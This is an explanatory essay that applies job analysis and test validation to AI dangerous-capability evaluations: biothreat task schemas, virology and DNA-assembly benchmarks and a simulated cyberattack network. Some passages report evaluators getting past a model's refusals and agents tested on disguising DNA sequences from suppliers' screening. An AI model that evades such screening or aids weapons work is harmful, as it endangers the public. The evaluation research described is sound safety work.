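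Small samples are also a problem. Suppose an analyst compares 15 high performers with 15 average ones on 20 attributes, none of which affects performance, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the 20 comparisons are independent, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "distinguishing" attribute. The final check on other employees is partly meant to catch such mistakes, but Du and colleagues say that organisations often skip it because it is expensive.

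To make the check less work, they set aside some of the interviews, have a language model score them on the chosen competencies, and compare the scores with those employees' known performance. They report strong predictive validity at a software outsourcing company. The procedure is sensible, but it depends on the company's own view of who performs well. If managers had favoured people who speak confidently, a competency model that rewarded confident speech would do well on this check.

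Job analysis and competency modelling can both include attributes other than ability. Dorsey and Oppler distinguish "can do" characteristics, such as knowledge and skill, from "will do" ones, such as motivation and personality, which is close to the distinction between capability and propensity. An employer usually wants a single prediction of how someone will perform, so it can combine the two in one score. An evaluator who wants to know what a model could do under pressure from a determined user has to keep them separate.

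### From a test score to performance at work

The psychologist still has to show that the test helps predict how people will perform as lifeguards, however she chose the attributes to test. In 1989, the psychologists John Binning and Gerald Barrett set out the inferences this involves. Their scheme includes two things we can observe, a test score and a measure of performance (the criterion measure), and two we can only infer, the attribute behind the score and job performance as a whole.

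Choosing the criterion measure is harder than it looks. The pool's managers care about drownings, but the pool may not have had one in 20 years, and a drowning may not be the lifeguard's fault. Dan Putka, another speaker at the workshop, recommended measuring what people do and leaving out results they can't control. The managers could sink a dummy without warning during a shift and time how long the lifeguard takes to notice.

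| Inference | At the pool | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From score to attribute | People who do well on the video test have good sustained attention | They also do well on other tests of attention, and gamers have no special advantage |
| From score to criterion measure | People who do well on the video test notice the dummy sooner | Compare the scores and times of the same lifeguards |
| From criterion measure to performance | People who notice the dummy sooner also watch real swimmers better | Compare drill times with recordings of ordinary shifts |
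| From attribute to performance | People with good sustained attention watch the pool better | The job analysis, and earlier research on similar work |
| From score to performance | People who do well on the video test watch the pool better | No direct evidence, so the case rests on the other inferences |

The pool needs to make the last inference, and can support it in more than one way. Using the dummy to support it is called criterion-related validation, and using sustained attention is called construct-related validation. In content-related validation, the psychologist argues that the test resembles the job closely enough to count as a sample of it. This argument works well for towing a dummy, which is nearly what lifeguards do in a rescue. It works less well for watching videos, because applicants know that something is about to happen and only have to concentrate for 20 minutes.

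Each route can fail at either step, and two moderately good steps don't guarantee a good result. Suppose the video scores have a correlation of 0.4 with performance in the drill, and the drill has a correlation of 0.5 with real performance, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The correlation between video scores and real performance could then be anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.99, so people with higher video scores could even perform worse in reality. For example, the videos and the drill might be related only because some people are good at guessing when someone is testing them, which doesn't help them in their everyday work. To rule this out, the psychologist needs some reason to believe that both measures reflect the same thing, so even statistical validation depends on a decent idea of the construct.

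She can also choose whom to test. Testing current lifeguards gives her an answer within weeks, but they have had training and may not try as hard as applicants. Testing applicants is more realistic, but she has to wait until they have worked long enough for her to judge their performance. If another pool has done such a study, she may be able to use its results, provided she can show that the jobs, tests and measures of performance are alike. Psychologists call this a transportability argument, and it is another use for a job analysis.

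### Why American employers have to show that a test is job-related

US employers have a legal reason to write all this down. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer can be liable for a test that disadvantages people of a particular sex or race, even if nobody intended it. An employer whose test has this effect must show that the test is "job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity" (National Law Review, *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2026).

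Suppose 60% of men and 42% of women pass the dummy-towing test. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, and regulators have generally treated anything below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The pool can defend the test with the job-analysis matrix, which links strong swimming to a task that everyone rated as extremely important. The old 200-metre race would be harder to defend, since no task requires a lifeguard to swim that far at speed.

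In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which are part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The guidelines let an employer justify a test by its content to the extent that the test is a representative sample of the job. They also require a job analysis for most validity studies.

The federal government is withdrawing these guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The federal personnel office dropped its references to them from 31 July, although agencies must still use job-related and professionally developed procedures, according to NT Lakis (2026). On 16 October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw most of its own version. But the wording in Title VII remains, as do the professional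 standards of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, which define validity as how well evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of the scores.

The Justice Department also wants courts to treat common selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", so that anyone who objects would have to show otherwise. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former leaders of the Commission strongly criticize this standard. The presumption would remove much of the pressure on employers to find out whether their tests measure anything useful, and a rejected applicant isn't in a good position to carry out a job analysis.

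### How accurate are the ratings?

Almost every number in the lifeguard example came from somebody's opinion, so the methods are only as good as those opinions. In 2003, Dierdorff and Wilson combined 46 studies of how consistently people rate jobs. After adjusting for the number of raters and the length of the scales, they found more agreement about specific tasks than about general work activities. The people who did the job were the least consistent raters, even though they know the most about it. Some of their disagreement may reflect real differences in their work, since a lifeguard on the early shift has a different job from one who works on Saturdays.

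Averaging helps if the errors are random. Let r be the reliability of one person's ratings, where 1 means no random error and 0 means nothing else. The reliability of the average of k people's ratings is then:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Even with a poor r of 0.3, the average of ten people's ratings has a reliability of about 0.81. Recruiting more raters is therefore an easy way to reduce the effect of random disagreement, but it does not reduce errors that the raters share.

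In 1997, Morgeson and Campion listed 16 possible sources of inaccuracy in job analysis. Some are social, such as going along with the boss in a group discussion or exaggerating a job's demands to look important. Others are cognitive, such as tiring during a long questionnaire or relying on a stereotype of the job. They drew much of the list from research in other parts of psychology, so it was more a set of warnings than of measured effects.

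In a 2004 experiment, Morgeson and colleagues tested one of the warnings. They randomly assigned workers to rate either tasks or the corresponding abilities, using statements that were the same apart from the words "ability to". Workers claimed more of the abilities than of the tasks, mainly because they endorsed abilities that their job didn't need. For example, a lifeguard who has never given first aid to a diver would hesitate to say that he does it, but might agree that the job requires the ability.

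Inflated ratings are especially troublesome because they can make the data look better. If all the lifeguards rate every task at 5, they agree perfectly, but the psychologist has learned nothing about what to test. She can catch some inflation by adding a few tasks that no lifeguard performs and seeing who claims to do them. She can also ask supervisors for separate ratings, or compare the ratings with records of what the lifeguards did.

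The step from tasks to attributes is harder to check, because nobody can watch a lifeguard's shift and count the uses of "sustained attention". In 2004, Lievens, Sanchez and De Corte studied this step in competency modelling, where raters often have to judge which attributes a job needs without a list of its tasks. Inexperienced raters agreed poorly and had trouble telling jobs apart. A mix of people who knew the jobs well did better. Experts agreed more and distinguished the jobs better when they also had information about the tasks. This is fairly good evidence for listing the tasks first, even when an organisation mainly wants a competency model.

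Vague competencies make the problem worse. A model that includes "communication" and "safety focus" could describe a lifeguard, a nurse or a crane operator, and two psychologists could write completely different tests from it. A description of what the person does, such as "notices within ten seconds when a swimmer goes under", leaves much less room for interpretation. A task force led by Shippmann compared the two methods in 2000 and judged job analysis generally more rigorous, but competency modelling better connected to an organisation's goals. Du and colleagues say that even the same team of experts may not reach the same results twice. They present this as a known problem without measuring it, and they are promoting a replacement for those experts, but the claim is plausible for any method in which people summarise hundreds of pages of interviews by hand.

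Even consistent, specific ratings can be wrong. Dorsey and Oppler write that when experts judge which work activities an AI system could perform, agreement is necessary, but somebody has to compare the judgements with how AI systems actually carry out those activities to establish that they are valid. Similarly, if the experts think sustained attention matters most for lifeguards, the pool's managers can check whether lifeguards who are good at it find the sunken dummy sooner. They need enough lifeguards for this check and must be willing to let some of them fail.

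## Analysing a harmful project as if it were a job

Several groups have used a method close to job analysis to write evaluations. They asked experts to break a biological weapons project into tasks, then wrote test questions about those tasks. They relied on experts because evaluators can't watch people build biological weapons the way a psychologist can watch lifeguards work.

Few evaluators seem to compare a harmful project to a job. Dorsey and Oppler apply job analysis to AI systems, but only for ordinary occupations. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) give what is probably the most detailed published breakdown of a harmful project. They draw on research into terrorism and threat assessment and never mention job analysis. Other groups write about "risk chains" or "elements of success". The steps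 resemble those of job analysis because the problem is similar, and evaluators who depart from the psychologists' method may not have known it existed.

### Three complaints about lists of questions

Ackerman and colleagues started out dissatisfied with existing tests, especially the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, which serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because WMDP's creators wanted to help researchers make models "unlearn" dangerous facts rather than to imitate laboratory work.

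Ackerman and colleagues make three criticisms of such tests. The first is that the questions are unconnected. A model might fail 75% of them, but if the 25% it gets right all concern the same task, its answers could add up to fairly complete instructions for that task. A long list can also exaggerate progress, because one new skill may raise the score on 20 questions that depend on it.

The second criticism is that the questions don't distinguish between attackers. A state programme might want help with a cutting-edge technique, while a small group of extremists might need help with the basics. Ackerman and colleagues think WMDP leans towards sophisticated threats, although unskilled attackers are more likely to try and have more to gain from a model.

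Their third criticism is that much of the work isn't biology. Attackers also have to choose a target and avoid the police, and these choices affect the technical ones.

The last of the project's three papers adds two criticisms. Most tests measure whether answers are right, but not whether a search engine would have done as well. Tests that replace real weapons agents with harmless relatives may also mislead, because the published information about the two can be very different.

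### Ten experts, 117 tasks

Ackerman and colleagues drafted an outline of a bacterial weapons project and asked ten biosecurity experts what was missing or wrong. Some had worked for the FBI or the White House science office, and others at medical schools and policy institutes. The resulting outline has nine categories, divided into 27 elements. They call it a "schema" rather than the usual "chain" because attackers can take alternative routes and return to earlier stages.

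The same ten experts then listed the tasks that an attacker would need to complete for each element. They had two instructions that shaped the list. They were to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, and to include only requirements that would probably hold for at least five years. After merging duplicates, the team had 117 tasks, and the experts classified each one in four ways:

- whether it is essential or merely makes success more likely
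- whether it applies to every project or only to certain agents, objectives or routes
- whether it is technical, operational or both
- how much an AI model could help, from "None" to "Extensive"

Next, seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. The team included the non-experts to imitate unskilled attackers. At least three people wrote questions for each task, and five did for tasks where the experts thought AI could help extensively. They wrote 2,991 questions in total, which the framework calls queries.

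The researchers discarded more than half of these, leaving 1,361. They removed queries that nobody could understand or that people could easily answer without AI, and merged those with the same meaning. They set aside queries about terrorism in general for possible use in other tests, and saved some very specific ones for a later stage.

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Queries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
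| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |

A query must be turned into a prompt before it can be given to a chatbot. For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) generated more than 7,000 candidate prompts by having people write them online, running exercises in which participants played attackers, and searching existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates, checked whether each prompt could reveal uplift, and kept 1,010.

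### Where the method departs from job analysis

| | Job analysis of lifeguards | Biothreat framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who describes the work | Lifeguards and their supervisors | Biosecurity experts who have never done it |
| How they rate tasks | Frequency and importance | Necessity, context, type and potential for AI help |
| How tasks lead to a test | Experts infer the attributes each task requires, and the test measures those | Writers think of questions an attacker would ask about each task |
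| What determines the weights | The importance of the tasks that need each attribute | Mostly how many questions survive the filters |
| How anyone checks the result | Compare scores with performance at the pool | Experts judge the model's answers |

Some of these differences are improvements. Frequency means little for a project that a group attempts once, so it makes sense to ask instead whether a task is essential. The ratings for context are also useful, because a task that matters only on one route shouldn't count against a model that could help with another route.

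The missing step between tasks and questions is more of a problem. The psychologist at the pool could say that sustained attention matters for three different tasks, and test it once. The biothreat framework has no list of attributes, so evaluators can't conclude anything definite about one task from a good score on the questions about another. If attackers adopted a new production method, evaluators would need new questions, whereas a test of general laboratory troubleshooting might still be informative. But the framework avoids the hardest judgement in job analysis, which is guessing what attributes lie behind a task. It rests on the more modest claim that the questions are a fair sample of what attackers would want to know.

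The weights are hard to defend even under that modest claim. Acquisition has more than nine times as many queries as attack enhancement, so a simple average across queries would give it more than nine times the weight, though nobody decided it was that much more important. The query counts partly reflect how many tasks the experts listed and how many extra people wrote questions where the experts expected AI to help.

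Removing easy questions suits a test of uplift, since a model that repeats what anyone can find adds little. But a similar side effect is that the test can't estimate how likely an attacker is to finish the whole project, which includes the easy steps too. Removing the general questions about terrorism has the same effect. The team's third criticism of earlier tests was that they ignore non-biological material, but it then set aside some of that material itself. This was sensible because those questions would fit better in a broader security test, but someone has to run that test too.

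### What the pilot found

Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the prompts on one open model in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*. The model refused only 8.1% of the prompts, and they don't name it because they didn't want to publicise that. The rate is low partly because they worked to get past refusals so that they would have more answers to assess.

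Fifteen experts rated the 942 usable answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, and the hazard to public safety if it became widely available. They also rated its novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it. The researchers set two thresholds, 6 for cautious people and 8 for people who will tolerate more risk.

| Answers at or above the threshold | Threshold of 6 | Threshold of 8 |
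|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Complete | 42.3% | 13.0% |
| Hazardous | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the model poses a relatively low risk, and give it an overall grade of B+ at the cautious threshold and A− at the other.

That conclusion depends heavily on the hazard ratings. The paper also reports that 47.6% of answers were either hazardous or both accurate and complete at the cautious threshold, so about 40% were accurate and complete, including the 10% that were also hazardous. The team had kept only prompts that people couldn't easily answer with ordinary search, so by its own reasoning an accurate and complete answer provides some uplift. The experts evidently thought most of this help was harmless. They may be right, since many hard questions about a weapons project have harmless answers, but a reader who trusts their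 hazard ratings less would worry about 40% of the answers rather than 10%.

The combined risk score has a different problem. As printed, its main part multiplies two quantities:

(hazard × 5) × (accuracy × completeness / 2)

The printed formula multiplies two quantities, so an answer with top marks would score 2,500, yet the thresholds are 55 and 70 and the average is 33. If the formula adds them instead, the maximum is 100 and a typical answer gets about 35, so the multiplication sign is probably a misprint. Adding them would let a high score on one quality make up for a low score on another. Before adjustments for novelty and other factors, a perfectly accurate and complete answer gets 50 points from the second part, so it would reach the cautious threshold with a hazard rating of only 1 out of 10.

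Results by category are also hard to interpret. Overall, 47.6% of answers were "either" hazardous or accurate and complete, but the share in every category is between 76% and 94%, which is impossible if the figures measure the same thing. The category figures seem to count answers that passed on any one rating. The stricter figures for answers that passed on all three ratings are more believable. They range from zero for operational security to 16% for weaponization, and the researchers don't consider the differences drastic. The zero appears to come from only 29 answers, so it could easily be due to chance.

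The grades also don't address the team's own first criticism. Ninety-four dangerous answers scattered over dozens of tasks are much less useful to an attacker than 94 that cover one route from beginning to end. The schema links every prompt to a task, so the team could check how the answers are distributed, but the report card doesn't show this.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Questions about tasks can only test what someone can put into words. A lot of laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people have it but can't easily explain it. Experts disagree about how much the need for tacit skill protects the public.

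In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) think evaluators rely too much on the assumption that building such weapons takes tacit knowledge, meaning hands-on skill that is hard to put into words. They point to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make explosives. From cases like this they derive "elements of success", the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They want benchmarks that follow the structure of the tasks and test whether a model can guide someone through each important element.

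The proposal is better than the evidence for the risk. One man's success shows that an amateur can do difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and gave up. Chemistry may also be a poor guide to growing viruses. The wet-lab trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues is evidence against the idea that accurate instructions are enough, since novices with newer models were no more likely to finish the core tasks. But that trial lasted eight weeks, and a determined person could keep practising for years.

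SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, tried to test some tacit knowledge directly with its Virology Capabilities Test. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio asked 68 virologists for problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of more than 500 questions, 322 remained, 221 of them with an image.

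This resembles the critical incident technique that the psychologist used with the lifeguards. SecureBio says the test covers the problems that virologists expect people to fail to solve without experienced guidance. That is a good way to find a bottleneck, and it probably explains why Ho and Berg consider the test much more informative than WMDP. They also prefer it to an older test that inserts errors into published protocols, since a real attacker could look up the correct version.

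Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports about 52% for a model released this year. The virologists' scores are oddly low for a test of expert knowledge. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, which models are surprisingly good at predicting and individual virologists aren't. If so, the test measures something closer to the combined advice of a department than the skill of one virologist.

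The test can't measure everything that people mean by tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg distinguish "somatic" knowledge, which people acquire by using their hands, and no written question tests it. As SecureBio acknowledges, the test also doesn't measure danger as such, because virologists use all these methods every day for good purposes. An evaluator has to supply the link to a threat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of a small group of novices with about $15,000. It assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for them, and infers that expert-level advice on those techniques would be concerning. This reasoning links a capability to a threat, much as the matrix links a lifeguard's tasks to the attributes worth testing.

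### Testing the work itself

A job applicant can describe how to tow a drowning person and still be unable to do it, which is why the psychologist included a dummy. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, take the same approach to AI agents, giving them software tools and checking what they produce. They recommend that such benchmarks follow seven principles:

1. Measure abilities that could help someone cause serious biological harm.
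2. Test models as agents with tools.
3. Cover a diverse range of abilities.
4. Choose tasks that correspond to steps on a path to harm.
5. Score results objectively, preferably by computer.
6. Make the tests quick enough to run on many models.
7. Compare the results with those of precisely described human experts.

The fourth principle is the closest to job analysis. Liu and colleagues write that if the tasks match the steps of a risk chain, evaluators can estimate a model's ability to complete the whole chain. Their own benchmark has only three tasks, in which an agent must design pieces of DNA that fit together, disguise a sequence from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and write code for a robot that assembles DNA.

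Every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score for designing the pieces, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worst at disguising sequences, where they had no published method to follow, and several refused to try.

The human experts averaged between 0.20 and 0.33 out of 1, but every task required programming in Python, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models outpaced the experts most consistently at programming. To some extent, then, the comparison shows that models program better than biologists do, and an attacker who can do the biology by hand doesn't need to write code for a robot. SecureBio also says that the three tasks cover a small part of what an attacker needs.

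### Attack chains in cybersecurity

People who analyse cyberattacks have much better material, because attackers leave traces. In 2011, researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into a "kill chain" of seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains a far more detailed catalogue, ATT&CK, of tactics and techniques that security teams have seen real attackers use. Its role is a bit like that of O*NET, the American database of occupations. Analysts can use it to describe very different attacks in the same terms and to check whether a test leaves something out. Its main gap is methods nobody has noticed yet.

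An evaluator can test each stage of an attack separately or have a model attempt the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute took the second approach, using a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. With the same computing budget for each model, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In April, the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps.

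The simulation is easier to attack than a well-defended company because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The result is therefore strong evidence about small, poorly defended networks and weaker evidence about well-defended organisations such as banks.

Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average but finished only 30% of the time, and these two figures give quite different impressions. An evaluator who has tested the steps of a project has to decide which kind of figure to report.

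### Averaging steps and completing a chain

Suppose a project has five steps. A model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time and at the fifth only 10% of the time. Its mean success rate is:

(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74

If the steps are independent and all of them are necessary, its chance of completing the project is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

A second model that succeeds 74% of the time at every step has the same mean, but a 22% chance of finishing. The mean is also a poor guide to which improvements to watch for. If the first model improved from 0.1 to 0.5 at its weak step, its chance of finishing would rise from 7% to 33%. If it became perfect at one of its strong steps instead, the chance would barely change.

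Real results can be just as uneven. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides biological risk into five stages and finds that help with ideation is already close to the maximum that tests can measure, and that help with design is substantial. But measured uplift for the full chain is low and uncertain, and hasn't risen steadily from one generation of models to the next. An average over the stages would hide these differences. The choice of rule also matters in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). More than 10% of experts' ratings were at expert level in all four weapons domains, which passed one of the paper's thresholds, but only the radiological domain met both criteria set in advance for further review.

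Multiplying is only correct if each number is the chance of success at a step given success at the earlier ones. Evaluators usually test steps separately, so the product can be too low or too high. If several steps need the same skill, a model that gets through one is more likely to get through the others, and the true chance is higher than the product. But separate tests also start each step with perfect materials. In a real project, a slightly contaminated culture from the second step might ruin the third, so the true chance could be lower. The 32-step simulation avoids this problem because the model's earlier mistakes carry over into later steps.

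Even if an evaluator doesn't know how the steps are related, the chance of finishing can't exceed the chance of completing the weakest necessary step. The first model's chance is at most 10%, while the second's could be anywhere from zero to 74%. Assuming independence is therefore fairly harmless when one step is very weak, but risky when all the steps are moderately good.

That limit holds only if the attacker really has to take the weak step, and take it once, with only the model's help. The last three rows of this table relax those conditions for the first model:

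| Situation | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| As above | 7% |
| There is a second, independent way past the weak step, which works 30% of the time | 24% |
| The attacker can make ten independent attempts at the weak step and recognises success | 43% |
| A skilled person does the weak step and succeeds 80% of the time | 52% |

A low score at one step is reassuring only about attackers who can't get around that step. Multiplying the success rates for all 117 tasks in the biothreat schema would make no sense, because some tasks are optional and others belong to alternative routes. An evaluator would need the experts' ratings of necessity and context to pick out the essential tasks on a single route, and the team could make much more use of those ratings than it has so far.

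ABC-Bench provides a small example of human help improving a model's result without adding biological expertise. In three laboratory runs, a person loaded the model's code onto a robot and passed back any error messages, without correcting the code. All three runs assembled the DNA successfully, a better result than the model had achieved in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its own work when it was alone.

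Many scores aren't probabilities. If a marking scheme gives half marks for meeting half the requirements, a model could score 0.5 at every step without completing any of them. Evaluators who want to multiply scores across steps should count only complete successes.

### An analysis without anyone who does the job

An analysis of lifeguarding can draw on lifeguards, who know the work best. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on their team or among their participants has planned or carried out a biological attack, so they rely on past cases and deduction. They argue that experts who have studied many threats have a broader view than most attackers do. That seems true, but people with a broad view of a job may still not know where those doing it get stuck.

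This problem is more serious for some categories than others. Production is not so different from lifeguarding in this respect, because thousands of people grow bacteria legally, and evaluators can watch them, interview them and record how often they fail. For target selection or operational security, evaluators have only a handful of historical cases, mostly ones in which somebody got caught. It would be reasonable to trust the schema's technical tasks more than its operational ones, and to spend more effort looking for missing operational tasks.

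Omissions are harder to spot because the same ten experts were used for both the schema and the tasks. If none of them thought of an element, none would have listed its tasks. Ackerman and colleagues also don't report how much the experts agreed. A second panel could have listed tasks without seeing the first panel's work, and the overlap between the lists would have given some idea of how complete they were. The exercises in which participants play attackers help a little, because the team used them partly to find prompts that its other methods missed.

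Outsiders can't easily check the list either. The team publishes the category names but shares the ordered list of tasks only with people it has vetted, because the list could serve as a blueprint. That is clearly the right decision, but it limits the usual protection against a bad job analysis, which is that anyone can see which task justifies which question.

The instruction to choose tasks that will stay the same for five years is harder to defend. It makes results comparable from year to year, but the tasks describe how people would carry out the project with today's methods, and a model may help most by making some of those tasks unnecessary. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover language models connected to automated laboratories or specialised biological design tools. A model could score poorly on questions about a manual technique even though an attacker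 could use the model to run a machine that replaces that technique.

When the method behind a harmful project changes, the schema's layers make the task list easier to repair, because the team can rewrite the tasks under one element and leave the rest alone. Somebody still has to notice the change. Tests that fix the goal and let the model choose its own steps are more likely to reveal it, as long as the scoring doesn't penalise an unexpected route. For cyberattacks, evaluators can build such tests in a simulated network. For biology, they can build them only with harmless organisms, so they still need a task list for the parts that nobody should practise.

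## Defining targets for a system with no fixed role

The psychologist at the swimming pool could defend testing sustained attention because lifeguards have to watch the water. An evaluator who receives a general-purpose model and has to decide what to test has no job to point to. The difficulty is easier to examine as an argument:

1. Job-based testing justifies a target by showing that a defined job requires it.
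2. A general-purpose model has no defined job.
3. Job-based testing therefore can't justify a target for a general-purpose model.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An employer can use a test without knowing why it predicts performance, but the test has to predict performance in a particular job, because nobody could check whether, for example, a swimming test predicts doing well in general.

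The second premise is more doubtful, because people use AI for a narrower range of work than its generality suggests. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) sorted 13,275 AI applications by the work activity each helps with, and found that 92% fell under 6.8% of the activities, all of which involve handling information. And when a company installs a model to answer customers' emails, the model has a job that a psychologist could analyse in the usual way.

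But these facts concern ordinary use, and dangerous use could be extremely rare. In January 2026, Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks that people had used Claude for. If one conversation in ten million helped somebody make a weapon, such statistics would not visibly change. The second premise is therefore true of the model itself, which dangerous-capability evaluations usually assess, even though it is false of many deployments.

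### Can a threat model supply the role?

An evaluator can argue that the threat model defines the missing role. Coaching a novice through the production of a virus is a role, for example, and experts can list what it requires. The biothreat framework's 117 tasks are roughly such a list. The evaluator can then justify testing virology troubleshooting by naming the role, the task and the point at which novices get stuck.

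This is a good defence of any single target, but a weaker one of the whole list. The pool is hiring for one job, so the psychologist has finished once she has covered its important tasks. The evaluator has to cover every dangerous role someone could give the model. Ten routes to harm, three kinds of attacker and three ways of using the model already make 90 roles, and the abilities they require may differ. The pool also decides what its lifeguards do, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control how people use them.

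The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong. A threat model can justify including a target if someone could put the model in the role described, but it can't justify leaving other targets out. This limitation is acceptable for a developer that wants to warn people about one danger, but not for one that wants to claim its model is safe.

### Tool, adviser or agent

Even a single threat model leaves the model's part in the project open. Suppose the project is a long series of laboratory experiments. The same model could contribute in three ways:

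| The model's role | Who decides what to do next | Abilities that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | An expert who gives it small, precise jobs | Accuracy on each job |
| Adviser | A novice who describes problems and follows advice | Explaining clearly, asking for missing details, noticing that the novice has misunderstood |
| Agent | The model | Keeping track of a long project, noticing failed steps, recovering from mistakes |

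A model could be excellent as a tool and useless as an agent, so a test of one role is weak evidence about the others. Real use often falls between the two. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so a model's role depends partly on who is using it.

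The role also affects what counts as a fair comparison with people. In *Abilities and skills*, written for the OECD, the psychologist Phillip Ackerman (not the Ackerman behind the biothreat framework) asks whether an AI system should have access to databases and other software when researchers compare it with a human worker. Employers seldom face this question, because everybody in a job normally gets the same tools. For dangerous capabilities, testers should follow the threat model and allow whatever tools the attacker could connect to the system.

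### Abilities that every adult has

People's abilities tend to go together. A person who can work out why a virology experiment failed can almost certainly also read a label, remember what happened yesterday and tell whether a parcel has arrived. An employer can therefore test a few abilities and assume many others. A model's abilities don't cluster this way, and researchers often call them "jagged".

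Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, explain why this is a problem for methods borrowed from hiring. Employers look for attributes that distinguish one candidate from another and assume that all candidates share the basics. Occupational skill lists, including O*NET's, have the same emphasis, so they leave out capacities that all adults have but an AI system may lack.

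A competency model can have a similar gap. For example, it might omit swimming because all the current lifeguards swim well. An analyst can fix that by going back to the job's tasks, but she is much less likely to notice a missing ability that every adult has, such as recognising a child, because no lifeguard would think to mention it.

Phillip Ackerman gives the example of sorting mail. Most people learn it quickly because they already recognise letters and numbers, but early AI struggled to read handwritten addresses. Reading medical scans is closer to the reverse, because people need long training while a machine mainly needs many examples. Ackerman knows of no suitable taxonomy of the skills that nearly all adults have. Psychologists had little reason to create one for hiring, because a test that everyone passes doesn't help an employer choose between applicants.

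When experts list the difficult parts of a weapons project, they list what is difficult for people. An AI agent might succeed at every task on the list and still fail at the project because it loses track of which samples it has already used. An evaluator who tested only the listed tasks would then overestimate the danger. The evaluator would also miss a sharp rise in danger if a later model could keep track of its samples, because scores on the listed tasks would stay the same.

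One partial remedy is to have agents attempt complete but harmless projects and to record where they go wrong. This would be a version of the critical incident technique, applied to agents instead of people. Another is to describe both tasks and AI systems in terms of general abilities, as Prunty and colleagues try to do for ordinary workplaces.

### What a human test measures in a model

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a model's score on a human test may not mean what the same score means for a person. They compare this to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

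Psychological tests may not suit models for two reasons. Psychologists choose and calibrate the questions using a sample of people, such as English-speaking adults, and a model doesn't come from that population. They also developed constructs like extraversion to describe how people differ from each other, and models may differ from each other in other ways.

A standard equation makes the first mismatch more precise:

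score on question i = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the hidden attribute, such as skill at troubleshooting. The loading λᵢ is how strongly the score on question i depends on ξ, αᵢ is the question's baseline, and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. The test lacks this property if α or λ differs between people and models.

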